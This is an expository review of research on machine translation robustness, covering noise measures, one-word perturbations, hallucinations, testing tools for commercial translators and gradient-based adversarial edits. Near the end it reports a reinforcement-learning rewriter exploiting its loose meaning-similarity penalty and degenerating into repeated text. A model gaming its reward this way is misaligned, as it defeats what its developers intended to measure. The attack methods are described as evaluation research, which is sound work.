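Like the classifier that labels every text "neutral", a system that translates every sentence as "Good morning" passes the test. Its CONSIS is perfect, and its ROBUST is 1 unless its BLEU on clean text is zero, which makes the ratio undefined.

No one would deploy the "Good morning" system, but a real system could plausibly have a milder version of the same problem. For example, if a system tends to leave out rare words, misspelling those words affects its output less. Neither measure is therefore very informative without the BLEU score on clean input, which Niu and colleagues report.

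Both measures also assume that the perturbation doesn't change the correct translation. If a typo turns "not" into "now", a system that correctly translates "now" gets a lower ROBUST score than one that still translates the word as "not". Some measures for worst-case edits therefore also score how much of the source's meaning the edit preserved.

### When a translator should keep the oddity

Parthasarathi, Sinha and colleagues (2021), in *Sometimes We Want Ungrammatical Translations*, object to the assumption more generally. Users do not always want a translator to correct their input without telling them. Language learners may want to see what they wrote, mistakes included. "The man bit the dog" is unusual, but its meaning is clear, and a poet may have chosen a strange word order on purpose.

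To measure this, they changed the word order of English sentences in 16 ways, without adding or removing words. Some rules swap nouns or verbs, some rearrange the sentence's grammatical tree, and others shuffle or reverse all the words. They then compared the translation of the changed sentence, $t^-$, with two different targets:

$$\beta_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}(g_i,\, t^-_i), \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{BLEU}(g^-_i,\, t^-_i)$$

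where $g$ is the normal reference, $g^-$ is the reference after the same change of word order and $N$ is the number of sentences. They call $\beta_1$ robustness and $\beta_2$ faithfulness.

For example, swapping the nouns in "The dog bit the man" gives "The man bit the dog", and the German reference changes from *Der Hund biss den Mann* to *Der Mann biss den Hund*. A system that outputs the new reference has translated the sentence correctly and scores 100 on $\beta_2$, but it scores zero on $\beta_1$ because its output shares no three-word sequence with the original reference. A system that outputs the more likely *Der Hund biss den Mann* scores 100 on $\beta_1$ and zero on $\beta_2$.

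Parthasarathi and colleagues tested four models on translation from English into seven languages. $\beta_1$ was generally higher than $\beta_2$, so the outputs were closer to a translation of the normal sentence than to a rearranged one. In one case, the largest model received "You give should up smoking" and produced exactly the German reference for "You should give up smoking". (With the correct English sentence it scored zero, presumably because it chose a different wording.)

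I think the comparison between $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ is somewhat unfair to the models, because even a very literal translation can get a low $\beta_2$. If a program randomly shuffles the English and German words separately, the two orders have no reason to match. Noun swaps are a better test, but they can still make the reference ungrammatical. Swapping the nouns in *Die Frau sah den Hund* ("The woman saw the dog") gives *Die Hund sah den Frau*, in which both articles are wrong, and a system that writes correct German loses points. $\beta_1$ is also a plain BLEU score on perturbed text, so it rises with general translation quality, which is the flaw Niu and colleagues set out to fix.

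Parthasarathi and colleagues suggest that the models may behave as if they first reconstructed the normal sentence and then translated it. Later work found something like this for smaller errors. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) put one wrong article, preposition or singular/plural form into each sentence and followed the wrong word's vector through the layers of the network that reads the source. In the first half of the layers, the error became easier to detect from the vector. Across all the layers, the vector moved closer to that of the correct word. Some convergence is expected, since each layer mixes in information from the surrounding words, which are the same in both versions. But the researchers also identified components that pushed the vector towards the correct form, and models relied on these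 more after training on sentences with errors.

Whether such repair is desirable depends on the kind of non-standard language. Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025), in *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, compared how human translators handled 12 kinds in four collections of social media text. Translators corrected spelling and grammar in all four, which supports the assumption behind ROBUST for ordinary typos. They differed on features that writers use on purpose, such as stretched-out letters, which were removed in one collection but kept in the other three, where French "ouiii" becomes "yesss". The two most different collections agree on only 5 of the 12 kinds.

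A BLEU score on such text therefore depends partly on which convention the reference follows. When Nishimwe and colleagues gave language models explicit instructions about these features, the scores changed considerably and improved when the instructions matched those used for the references.

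## One-word changes to correct sentences: unstable, invented and unchanged translations

In *The Unreasonable Volatility of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Fadaee and Monz (2020) changed one word at a time and kept the sentences correct, so misspellings or deliberately odd wording could not explain bad translations, even in part.

One of their German sentences, *Ich bin erleichtert und sehr bescheiden*, means "I am relieved and very humble". Their system translated it acceptably as "I am relieved and very modest". Without *sehr* ("very"), the output became "I am easier and modest". *Sehr* does not modify *erleichtert* ("relieved"), which the system had translated correctly in the longer sentence.

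### Four edits that introduce no errors

Fadaee and Monz took sentences from the 2013 to 2018 test sets of WMT, an annual translation competition, and edited them by four rules:

- Delete an adverb from a list of the 50 most frequent ones ("Rome now has a Martin Luther Square" loses its "now").
- Add between 1 and 5 to a number ("30 years ago" becomes "31 years ago").
- Insert a common word where it fits ("she is the only person" becomes "she is also the only person").
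- Switch the gender of a person ("He received" becomes "She received"), which doubles as a test of bias.

For insertions, they needed a way to tell whether a word fits. They estimated the probability of a word $w$ from the two words to its left, $\ell$, and the two to its right, $r$:

$$P(w \mid \ell, r) = \frac{C(\ell\, w\, r)}{\sum_{v} C(\ell\, v\, r)}$$

Here $C$ is the number of times a sequence occurs in the WMT data, and the sum runs over every word $v$ that could fill the gap. They inserted a word only if this probability exceeded a threshold. They made matching edits to the reference translations, and avoided negation because it can legitimately change the structure of the whole translation. A few edits produced nonsense such as "October 34th", which a system can translate as easily as a real date.

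This gave 10,000 variations, which they translated between German and English using a recurrent network and a transformer. A recurrent network processes a sentence one piece at a time. In a transformer, the newer design, each piece can draw directly on all the others.

Fadaee and Monz measured the change between two translations by edit distance, the number of subwords one must insert, delete or replace to turn one translation into the other. They also measured the span from the first difference to the last. Ideally, the distance would be at most 2 and the span zero. They called a change major if both numbers were above 10 and minor if both were below 10, so two small differences at opposite ends of a long sentence count as neither. Major changes occurred in 18% of the recurrent network's translations and 13% of the transformer's.

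The most striking example is a German news item about an accident involving a bus with 43 senior citizens on board. The system translated this part correctly. When the number was 45, the accident involved "a 45-year-old coach as a passenger". It isn't obvious why, since 43 is just as plausible an age as 45. (Neither translation was good throughout. The first turned the town of Krummhörn into "Krummaudin", and the second left it out.)

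### Why the human figures are higher

Annotators then compared 400 randomly chosen pairs of translations. They judged that the edit had changed translation quality in 26% of cases for the recurrent network and 19% for the transformer.

These figures differ from the 18% and 13% because the automatic rule measures how much of the wording changed, while the annotators judged whether one translation was better than the other. Replacing "relieved" with "easier" ruins a translation but alters only a few subwords, so the rule doesn't count it as major. A translation can also change a lot without getting worse. When a number in a book title went from 97 to 101, "the US" became "the United States" and "talks about" became "writes about", and the annotators saw no difference in quality.

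The human figures can be higher only if damaging small changes outnumber harmless large ones. Fadaee and Monz also found that pairs with minor changes contained very few unexpected differences, which is a little hard to reconcile with this. Perhaps much of the damage was in pairs that were neither major nor minor, or perhaps the 400 happened to include many major changes.

The 26% may include edits that improved the translation as well as edits that made it worse, because the annotators ranked the two versions. The transformer's advantage is also uncertain, because the margin of error with 400 pairs is about 4 points either way, or about 6 if the 400 were split between the two systems.

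Fadaee and Monz suspect that the systems are volatile because they don't build the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its parts. A system that did would translate "Mary is 10 years old" and "Mary is 11 years old" the same way, whether correctly or not. They didn't test this directly, and the harmless rewordings have a simpler explanation. A translation system searches for the output with the highest probability. If two good wordings have almost the same probability, nearly any change to the source can change which one the system chooses, much as a tiny change in score flips a label near a classifier's threshold. This doesn't explain the faulty translation in the example of the 45-year-old coach, because that output wasn't a good wording.

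### Translations with no basis in the source

Sometimes the output is unrelated to the source. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) named such outputs hallucinations and showed that inserting a single word or punctuation mark could produce them.

They used a version of BLEU that counts only single words and two-word sequences, so that any overlap raises the score. They first discarded sentences whose original translation scored 0.09 or less against the reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then inserted a common, mid-frequency or rare word, or a punctuation mark, at the start, in the middle, near the end or at the end of each remaining sentence. If the new translation scored 0.01 or less against the original translation, meaning that the two had almost no words in common, they counted it as a hallucination.

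According to *Hallucination*, a set of online notes on the paper, one-word changes could make a recurrent system hallucinate on 73% of German test sentences when it chose the likeliest next piece at each step. The figure fell to 48% with beam search, which keeps several partial translations in play. A small transformer hallucinated on about 15%.

These rates give the share of sentences for which at least one insertion caused a hallucination. The researchers could insert any of about 300 words, or punctuation, at four positions, so each sentence had over a thousand possible insertions. Trying many edits and keeping the worst is close to searching for optimised edits, and it doesn't show how often one stray word would cause a hallucination. The criterion also counts outputs that merely break off early or copy the source, which later researchers classified separately.

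Shi, Grissom and Trinh (2022), in *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*, trained character-level transformers on United Nations documents in English and Chinese. They chose test sentences that the systems translated well (a BLEU score above 50), deleted each character in turn, and read every output that scored below 10. Deleting the first letter of "Maternal breastfeeding" produced a Chinese output about raising funds for UN peacekeeping operations.

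Such cases were very rare. Character deletions led to severe errors, which also included untranslated text and large omissions, 0.007% to 0.12% of the time, depending on the translation direction and the amount of training data. Deletions of whole words led to them 0.11% to 0.32% of the time.

Part of the gap between these rates and Lee and colleagues' comes from whether the rate is per deletion or per sentence. One English-to-Chinese system made 18 severe errors in 14,722 character deletions, or 0.12%. But those deletions came from only 351 sentences, so up to 5% of the sentences had at least one severe error. The rate also depends on how errors are detected. The same system had 96 outputs with scores below 10, including the 18 severe errors. In the other 78, it had only mistranslated a word, as when "occupational heath" (for "health") became "occupational ethics". Counting every low score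 as a hallucination would have made the rate about five times as high.

### Memorised sentences

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, proposed that a system is most likely to hallucinate on sentences it has memorised. They trained ten German–English transformers on different random subsets of the same 160,000 sentence pairs, and calculated how much better a sentence's translation was when the sentence had been in the training data:

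$$\text{mem}(i) = \mathbb{E}[M \mid i \in S] - \mathbb{E}[M \mid i \notin S]$$

where $S$ is the training subset and $M$ a quality score such as chrF. A high value means that the system translates the sentence well only if it has already seen it.

One test took the 100 sentences with the highest memorisation values and 100 random others, and inserted each of 30 common words or symbols in turn at the start. Of the memorised sentences, 51 produced at least one hallucination, with 431 hallucinations in at most 3,000 attempts (at least 14%). The random sentences produced one hallucination in total.

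This is a very large difference, but it depends on how memorisation is measured. The counts were 42 and 2 with BLEU as the quality score, but only 8 and 4 with exact matches to the reference. The experiment also used sentences from the training data, so it can't directly explain why a system hallucinates on new sentences, which are the usual input in practice.

### Larger systems and language models

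These experiments used small systems and one or two language pairs. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) tested much larger systems on translation from English into 31 languages. They tested M2M-100 (a family of systems that translate between 100 languages), SMaLL100 (a compressed version of the largest M2M-100 system) and ChatGPT. They perturbed the English sentences by misspelling words, changing the capitalization or inserting a common word at the start.

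Guerreiro and colleagues kept only sentences that every system translated with a score above 9, on a variant of BLEU, and of these they used the best-translated fifth. They counted a hallucination if the score fell below 3 after the perturbation. The first version of the paper gives these average rates, in percent, with the languages grouped by how much training data exists for them:

| System | Parameters | Little data | Medium | Plenty |
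|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 330 million | 0.213 | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| M2M small | 418 million | 0.261 | 0.140 | 0 |
| M2M medium | 1.2 billion | 0.083 | 0.035 | 0 |
| M2M large | 12 billion | 0.296 | 0.017 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | not disclosed | 0.059 | 0.183 | 0 |

No average hallucination rate exceeded 3 in 1,000, and hallucinations almost disappeared for languages with plenty of data. Larger systems didn't reliably hallucinate less, since the largest M2M system did worst on the languages with little data. SMaLL100 hallucinated less than the system it was compressed from on the first two language groups, possibly because its training gave every language pair equal weight.

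The published version adds GPT-4 and a human check, in which annotators found text detached from the source in over 85% of the detected cases. The language models failed in different ways from the M2M systems. Their output was in the wrong language, contained extra text or was a refusal, such as "there is no way to translate it to Vietnamese".

Guerreiro and colleagues also found that almost all of the language models' hallucinations went away when they asked for another translation of the same input. They ran ChatGPT at its default settings, which make its choice of words partly random, so some of the failures in its row of the table might have occurred without any perturbation. Translating the unperturbed sentences several times would have shown how many.

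They also conclude that hallucinations are unrelated to the quality of the original translation, because the correlation between the two is only −0.03 to −0.01. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correlation is bound to be close to zero when only about one output in a thousand is a hallucination. It would be only about −0.03 even if the original translations of the affected sentences had scored one standard deviation below the rest.

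Extra text is also hard to detect with methods built for older systems. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) explains that the detector ALTI+ flags outputs to which the source contributed very little. ALTI+ would miss a complete translation followed by an invented sentence, because most of that output comes from the source. Such an output would also usually pass Guerreiro and colleagues' test, since its score would be well above 3.

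More recent studies of language models show that hallucinations can be common without perturbation when a language has very little training data. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026), they were common in translations from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages. Some outputs were on religious themes unrelated to the source, and others contained racist or violent content. In *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025), annotators checked five models' translations between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language variety, and found hallucinated or inconsistent content in roughly 13% to 17% of outputs. The lowest rates came from prompts that included guidance on the dialect. This category is broader than Guerreiro and colleagues', so the rates aren't comparable with theirs.

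### Looking for changes in structure

Software engineers have used similar one-word edits to find errors in commercial translation services, where they can see only the outputs. In *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, He, Meister and Su (2019) assume that sentences differing in one word should have translations with the same grammatical structure. Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, as well as the same sentence with "cute people", but its translation of the version with "tall people" meant "I live on campus, I am tall".

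Their tool works in four steps:

1. Hide one noun or adjective in a sentence and have the language model BERT suggest replacements that fit the context.
2. Translate the original and all the variants.
3. Run a parser on each translation to label the grammatical relations between its words, such as subject or modifier.
4. Report the variant whose translation differs most in structure from the original's, if the difference exceeds a threshold.

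In the most accurate version, the difference between translations $t$ and $t'$ is

$$d(t,t') = \sum_r \left| n_r(t) - n_r(t') \right|$$

where $n_r$ is the number of relations of type $r$. A phrase can therefore move to another part of the sentence without raising an alarm, as "on Friday" often does.

Pinjia He and colleagues tried this on 200 sentences from CNN articles, translated into Chinese by Google and Bing. For Google, the tool made 92 reports, and 64 of them (69.5%) contained a real error. For Bing, 70 out of 100 did. About 30% of the reports were therefore false alarms, and people had to read every report to find them. Comparing the translations as strings of characters gave more false alarms, 45% for Google and 41% for Bing.

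Many of the errors were serious. Bing's translation of a sentence about a man who pleaded guilty to "lying to Congress" left out "to Congress", the detail that made the lie a crime. Google translated "bastions of privilege" correctly but turned "prisoners of privilege" into "prisoners' privilege".

The accuracy figures are somewhat generous, because a report counted as correct if either of its two translations contained an error. Among the Google reports, He and colleagues found 55 errors in the translations of the original sentences and another 45 that appeared only in the translations of the variants. Someone could have found the first 55 without the tool by reading the original translations. He and colleagues don't give an error rate for the pairs that the tool did not report, so it is hard to say how much better its choices are than random ones.

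*Automated Testing for Machine Translation via Constituency Invariance* (Ji, Feng and Liu, 2021) presents a successor that found between 1,590 and 2,212 errors in each of three services from 600 starting sentences, with about 77% precision. By the time of the paper, Bing had fixed 32% of the reported errors, Google 15% and the Chinese service Youdao 14%. These fixes are some evidence that the errors mattered, although regular updates might have removed a few anyway.

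### When a different sentence gets the same translation

A translation system can also be too insensitive to changes in meaning. At the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, the Norwegian team's cooks used Google Translate to order 1,500 eggs and received 15,000, because the Korean text had the wrong number. *Machine Translation Testing via Pathological Invariance* (Gupta, He and colleagues, 2020) uses this story to introduce PatInv, which reports an error when sentences with different meanings get identical translations. If "1,500 eggs" and "15,000 eggs" have the same Korean translation, at least one translation must be wrong. A test that compares the structure of the translations would miss this error, because they are identical.

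PatInv also uses BERT to replace a word, but the replacement has to change the meaning. The tool uses online dictionaries to discard synonyms, and it discards any variant whose grammatical structure differs from the original's. An optional filter removes pairs whose sentence embeddings are too similar. A second version deletes a word or phrase instead.

Gupta and colleagues ran it on the same 200 CNN sentences, translated into Hindi and Chinese by Google and Bing. In one case, Google's Hindi translation of a phrase about "a near system wide meltdown" contained no word for "meltdown", and it stayed the same when BERT replaced "meltdown" with "development".

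Across both services and both languages, the word-replacing version made 799 reports, of which 452 (56.6%) were correct. Accuracy varied a lot, with only 3 of 27 reports correct for Bing's Hindi translations. The optional filter at its strictest removed all false alarms but left only 28 correct reports. In all, Gupta and colleagues counted 308 wrong translations by Google and 223 by Bing.

Many of the false alarms came from edits that didn't change the meaning enough. BERT turned "this would take us closer to our goal" into "this would allow us closer to our goal". The result is bad English, but a reader would probably understand it the same way. Others occurred because the translation system repaired the sentence. After the tool deleted "months" from "Three months later", the Chinese translation still meant "three months later". Gupta and colleagues count this as a false alarm, but a language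 learner who wanted to see the mistake might disagree.

PatInv tested roughly 24,000 edited sentences for each combination of service and language, and fewer than 1% of the translations were identical to the original sentence's translation. The true number of ignored words is probably higher, because PatInv reports nothing if a system ignores the changed word but alters a comma elsewhere.

The two approaches find mostly different errors. Gupta and colleagues also ran He and colleagues' tool and Sun and colleagues' TransRepair on the same sentences in Chinese. Together, those two tools found only 36 of the 431 wrong translations that PatInv had found. PatInv generated almost eight times as many sentences as He and colleagues' tool, which gave it more chances to find errors but doesn't explain why the overlap was so small. A test that looks for unwanted changes can't detect a word that the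 system ignores every time.

Neither approach can find an error if the translation keeps its structure and changes along with the source. For example, a system might always translate "bank" as a river bank, regardless of context. *Towards General Error Diagnosis via Behavioral Testing in Machine Translation* (2023) therefore defines a stricter test, which a system passes only if it translates the original well and the edited sentence about equally well. However, this test requires a reference translation for every edited sentence.

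## Worst-case edits, and whether they keep the meaning

Tests with random typos measure how much quality a system loses on average. An adversarial edit is one that a person or program finds by searching for the change that does the most damage, so it shows how badly a system can fail but doesn't measure how often it will. Lee and colleagues' hallucination test was a crude search of this kind.

Searching for worst-case edits also makes it more likely that an edit changes the meaning of the sentence. A random typo does this only occasionally, but if a program may replace any word, the easiest way to change the translation is to change the meaning, and then the system may have done nothing wrong.

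### Ranking substitutions with a gradient

Trying every edit is too slow because, with a vocabulary of 40,000 words, a 20-word sentence allows about 800,000 single-word substitutions, each needing its own run of the system. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses a method from earlier research on text classifiers to estimate the effect of all these substitutions from a single run.

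To the network, the word in position $i$ is a vector $\mathbf{w}_i$. Michel and colleagues define a damage score $\mathcal{L}$, which rises as the system becomes less likely to produce the words of the reference translation. The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{w}_i}\mathcal{L}$ is the direction in which moving the word's vector would raise the damage fastest. Replacing the word with another, whose vector is $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$, moves it by $\hat{\mathbf{w}} - \mathbf{w}_i$, so the estimated extra damage is

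$$(\hat{\mathbf{w}} - \mathbf{w}_i)^\top \nabla_{\mathbf{w}_i}\mathcal{L}$$

The program calculates this estimate for every position and every candidate word, and makes the substitution with the highest value. In the main experiments, it changed up to three words per sentence. The estimate assumes that damage grows in proportion to the change in the word's vector, so it is less reliable when the new word's vector is very different from the original's. It also requires access to the network's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a commercial service.

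Michel and colleagues compared three versions, illustrated here with *Pourquoi faire cela ?* ("Why do this?"):

- Unrestricted substitution can use any word in the vocabulary. It replaced *Pourquoi* with *construisant* ("building").
- Nearest-neighbour substitution can use only the ten words with the most similar vectors. It chose *interrogez* ("interrogate").
- Character swapping can only misspell the word, by exchanging inner letters until the result is not in the vocabulary. It produced *Puorquoi*.

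### Comparing the damage on both sides

If an edit changes "Why do this?" to "Building do this?", no good translation of the edited sentence would match the reference translation of the original. Michel and colleagues therefore propose that an adversarial edit reveals a fault only if it preserves the meaning of the source sentence and destroys the meaning of the translation.

To measure this, they use two numbers. The source similarity $s_{\text{src}}$ compares the edited sentence $x_\delta$ with the original $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The relative drop in target quality is

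$$d_{\text{tgt}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s(y', y) - s(y'_\delta, y)}{s(y', y)}\right)$$

where $y'$ and $y'_\delta$ are the translations of the original and edited sentences, $y$ is the reference and $s$ is a similarity score such as chrF. This is 1 minus the ROBUST ratio that Niu and colleagues used a year later, except that improvements count as zero. The success score of an attack is the sum:

$$\mathcal{S} = s_{\text{src}} + d_{\text{tgt}}$$

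It exceeds 1 exactly when $d_{\text{tgt}} > 1 - s_{\text{src}}$, meaning that the translation has lost more than the source has. For the subword transformer translating French into English, with chrF as the similarity score, the results were:

| Type of edit | Source similarity | Relative drop in target quality | Success score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.727 | 0.253 | 0.98 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.765 | 0.186 | 0.95 |
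| Character swaps | 0.880 | 0.179 | 1.06 |

Unrestricted substitution damaged the translations most, with a drop of 25%. But it also removed 27% of the source's similarity to the original, so the source lost slightly more than the translation did. Character swaps were the only edits here to score above 1, although they damaged the translations least.

The pattern was similar for all twelve combinations of source language (French, German or Czech), network design and vocabulary type. Character swaps scored between 1.03 and 1.10, while nearest-neighbour substitutions always scored below 1. Unrestricted substitutions exceeded 1 only once, by 0.005.

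Earlier studies of attacks on translation had mostly measured only the damage to the output. A large drop in output quality is weak evidence of brittleness unless someone has also checked that the edits kept the meaning. An average below 1 doesn't show that the systems are robust, because many individual edits can still expose faults.

Michel and colleagues did not compare their attacks with three random misspellings per sentence, so it isn't clear how much of the damage from character swaps is due to the search for worst-case edits.

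### Does chrF measure meaning?

The success score is only as good as the similarity score behind it. To choose one, Michel and colleagues had annotators rate 900 pairs of original and edited French sentences, and 1,200 pairs of English references and translations, on this scale:

- 0: unrelated meanings, or one sentence is nonsense
- 1: same topic, but a different meaning
- 2: some key information differs
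- 3: only details differ
- 4: practically the same meaning, with some unnatural wording
- 5: practically the same meaning, and both sentences are well formed

For the French pairs, the correlation with human ratings was 0.59 for chrF, 0.44 for METEOR (a score that also matches word stems and synonyms) and 0.42 for BLEU. For the English pairs, the correlations were 0.50, 0.48 and 0.36, and chrF's small lead over METEOR was not statistically significant.

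chrF was the best of the three, but a correlation of 0.59 means it accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ratings. For character swaps alone, the correlation was just 0.38, perhaps partly because the ratings of misspelled sentences vary less. chrF also tends to score swaps higher than synonyms, since a misspelled word keeps most of its character sequences. When Michel and colleagues used METEOR instead, nearest-neighbour edits preserved the source better than swaps did in German and Czech, though not in French. The ranking of the attacks therefore depends somewhat on the measure.

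One of their examples shows how the scoring can go wrong. The edit turned *C'était en Juillet 1969* ("It was in July 1969") into *C'étiat en Jiullet 1969*, and the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969". A French reader would still understand the edited source, but the translation has lost the month, so the edit should count as a success by the criterion. However, the source similarity was only 0.54, and the measured drop in quality was zero because the reference translation happened to begin with "This is", which matched the broken output better than the good one.

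### Training on adversarial edits

Adversarial training adds edited sentences to the training data, paired with the original translations. Michel and colleagues trained on a weighted mix:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{NLL}(x, y) + \alpha\,\text{NLL}(x_\delta, y)$$

NLL is the ordinary training loss, which is lower when the system gives the reference a higher probability. With $\alpha = 1$, the system never sees an unedited source sentence. These are the results for a word-based recurrent network translating French into English:

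| Edits used in training | BLEU, clean text | Drop in chrF under character swaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.28 | 23.6% |
| Unrestricted, α = 1 | 33.96 | 25.7% |
| Unrestricted, α = 0.5 | 35.25 | 24.9% |
| Character swaps, α = 1 | 35.33 | 15.7% |
| Character swaps, α = 0.5 | 35.63 | 16.1% |

Training on swaps reduced the damage from swaps by about a third without lowering translation quality on clean text. Training only on unrestricted edits made translations of clean text worse, probably because the system learned to translate "Building do this?" as if it said "Why do this?". This drop in quality disappeared when clean sentences had half the weight in training.

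The robustness test used only swaps, which favours the system that trained on them. As with Belinkov and Bisk's random noise, the benefit may come from training on the same kind of edit used in the test rather than from preserving meaning.

Less strict edits can also improve a system if the training includes clean sentences too. Cheng, Jiang and Macherey (2019), in *Robust Neural Machine Translation with Doubly Adversarial Inputs*, used gradients to choose replacements from the ten words ranked as most probable by a language model in each position. In Chinese-to-English training, they changed up to a quarter of the source words. They also perturbed the earlier words of the translation that the network uses to produce the next one, so that it learned to recover from its own mistakes. BLEU on clean Chinese test sets rose by 2.25 on average. A probable replacement can change the meaning ("she"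 is about as probable as "he" in many sentences), so edits don't have to preserve meaning strictly to improve translation.

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, object to the requirement that edits keep the meaning of the source. If an edit changes "huge" to "light", a good system should translate the new word correctly, and failing to do so is a fault even though the meaning changed. This is hard to test because the new sentence has no reference translation.

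An earlier solution was to translate the sentence into the target language and back, and compare the result with the starting point. With $f$ as the system under test, $g$ as a second system that translates back and $r(x) = \text{BLEU}(x, g(f(x)))$, the damage is

$$d = 1 - \frac{r(x_\delta)}{r(x)}$$

But the mistake could come from $g$. Lai and colleagues therefore also translate $f(x_\delta)$ into the source language and back, and keep the edit only if this second round trip loses little. If $g$ translates $f(x_\delta)$ well, the mistake probably came from $f$. They acknowledge that this check can discard some genuine faults, because the second round trip also uses $f$.

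They then trained systems on each type of edit and tested them on translating English Reddit comments into French. Training on character swaps raised BLEU by 0.57, replacing random phrases on both sides without searching for damaging ones raised it by 0.62, and their own method raised it by 1.34. On clean text, character swaps slightly lowered the average scores (from 42.7 to 42.5 for Chinese to English). The search therefore helped in this experiment, but only when the second round trip was used to filter the results.

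### Programs that write difficult text

Recent systems translate many standard test sets so well that the scores no longer distinguish one system from another, and researchers have started using similar searches to write harder test sets. These searches usually score each translation with a quality estimator, a model that compares the translation with its source and needs no reference. An edit can therefore change the meaning of a text and still produce a valid test, because the translation is compared with the edited text. But a search for low scores may also find texts whose translations the estimator misjudges.

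Earlier generators had the stricter aim of making damaging edits that preserve meaning. *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes a program that learns to do this by trial and error. Michel (2021) reports in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* that the program used the measures from the 2019 paper as its reward.

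Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, instead had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite a text ten times, showing it the translation after each attempt, and kept the version with the worst estimated translation. This lowered the quality score of translations by the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from 89 to 77 out of 100. The score fell to 57 when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote texts from scratch, but a language model rated those texts only 30 for naturalness, compared with 83 for the revised texts and 93 for the originals.

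#### Beam search with a difficulty estimator

In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (August 2026), Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues returned to gradients. They used Sentinel, a model that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it. They ranked possible word substitutions by Sentinel's gradient, much as Michel and colleagues did, and used a beam search to keep the 50 best versions of the text at each step. They used a second model to reward grammatical text. In the stronger of their two methods, the first phase may produce nonsense, and a second phase makes it fluent by replacing words until a language model assigns the text a high probability.

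They applied this to 200 English texts and translated the results into five languages with NLLB (an open translation model with 3.3 billion parameters), TranslateGemma and Gemini 3 Flash. The average score from xCOMET, which estimates translation quality on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 to 0.82. The drop was 0.13 for NLLB, 0.11 for Gemini and 0.09 for TranslateGemma, so the texts were hard for strong systems too. Paraphrases with a similar amount of changed wording scored 0.88.

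The method does nothing to preserve the original meaning. For example, its edits turned "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today".

The fluency control only partly worked. The language model assigned the final texts about the same probability as the originals, but human ratings of grammar fell from 4.0 to 2.4 out of 5, and ratings of plausibility from 4.4 to 2.8. Human ratings of NLLB's translations fell much less, from 3.8 to 3.4, with overlapping margins of error. In one final text, certain methods "will not mince to people" with diabetes, which NLLB translated into German as not being helpful to them. This is a mistranslation, but it is unclear what a correct translation would be.

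Kalikman and colleagues also replaced two random words per text with common words. The average xCOMET score over the same systems and languages then fell to about 0.75, lower than after the search. Lowering the score therefore doesn't require a search, and the case for using one depends on its texts being more fluent than the randomly edited ones. The human raters didn't see the random versions, so their ratings can't show whether this is true.

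#### Reinforcement learning

In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (September 2026), Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a language model, to rewrite English texts. The model writes several versions of each text, and training makes versions with above-average rewards more likely. The reward rises as the estimated translation quality falls, and it includes smaller terms for grammar, length and similarity of meaning.

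The check on meaning is loose. A program compares the sentence embeddings of the two versions of the text and subtracts 0.8 points from the model's reward if their similarity is below 0.70. A drop of 0.16 in estimated quality adds the same amount, so the model can raise its total reward by changing the meaning if that makes the text hard enough. An earlier version of the check gave more reward for greater similarity, but the model then made only minimal edits.

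The researchers measured difficulty by translating the texts into Italian with two small systems, a 600-million-parameter NLLB and one from Helsinki. On the texts used for training, the average score from a reference-free version of COMET fell from 0.63 to 0.48. On an older test set the model had not seen, it fell from 0.74 to 0.54. Asking the untrained Llama model for harder text had almost no effect.

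Training against Sentinel alone also failed. It produced long sentences that Sentinel rated as difficult, but COMET scores rose slightly. This makes it less certain that Sentinel's guidance, rather than odd wording in general, lowered the scores in Kalikman and colleagues' experiment.

Ten German speakers then rated NLLB's German translations of 50 texts on a scale from 1 to 100. After rewriting, translation quality fell from 56.5 to 41.3, while the naturalness of the English fell from 67.1 to 60.0 and its grammar from 69.8 to 67.1. These ratings are better evidence than the automatic scores that the rewrites are harder to translate, because neither the raters nor the German translations were involved in the training. An automatic judge had rated the rewrites more natural than the originals, which suggests that such judges are a poor check on fluency.

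The researchers had to stop the training at the right moment. At step 2,000, a line about Guinness losing its cool became one about Guinness getting "its mojo whacked". By step 3,000, the whole text was "high-five" repeated, and the estimated translation quality was even lower.

The raters did not judge whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, and some rewrites clearly did not. In a text about Meghan, "another valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people" became "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk". This changes selling luxury to ordinary people into slumming it with them, so comparing the translations of the two sentences would not meet Michel and colleagues' criterion, even if the new sentence is a fair test by itself.

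## Typing errors and the large models that translate now

The translation systems of 2018 broke down on text full of typing errors, but today's models are many times larger and learn from far more text. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025, Ben Peters and André Martins tested whether these models are still as sensitive to such errors.

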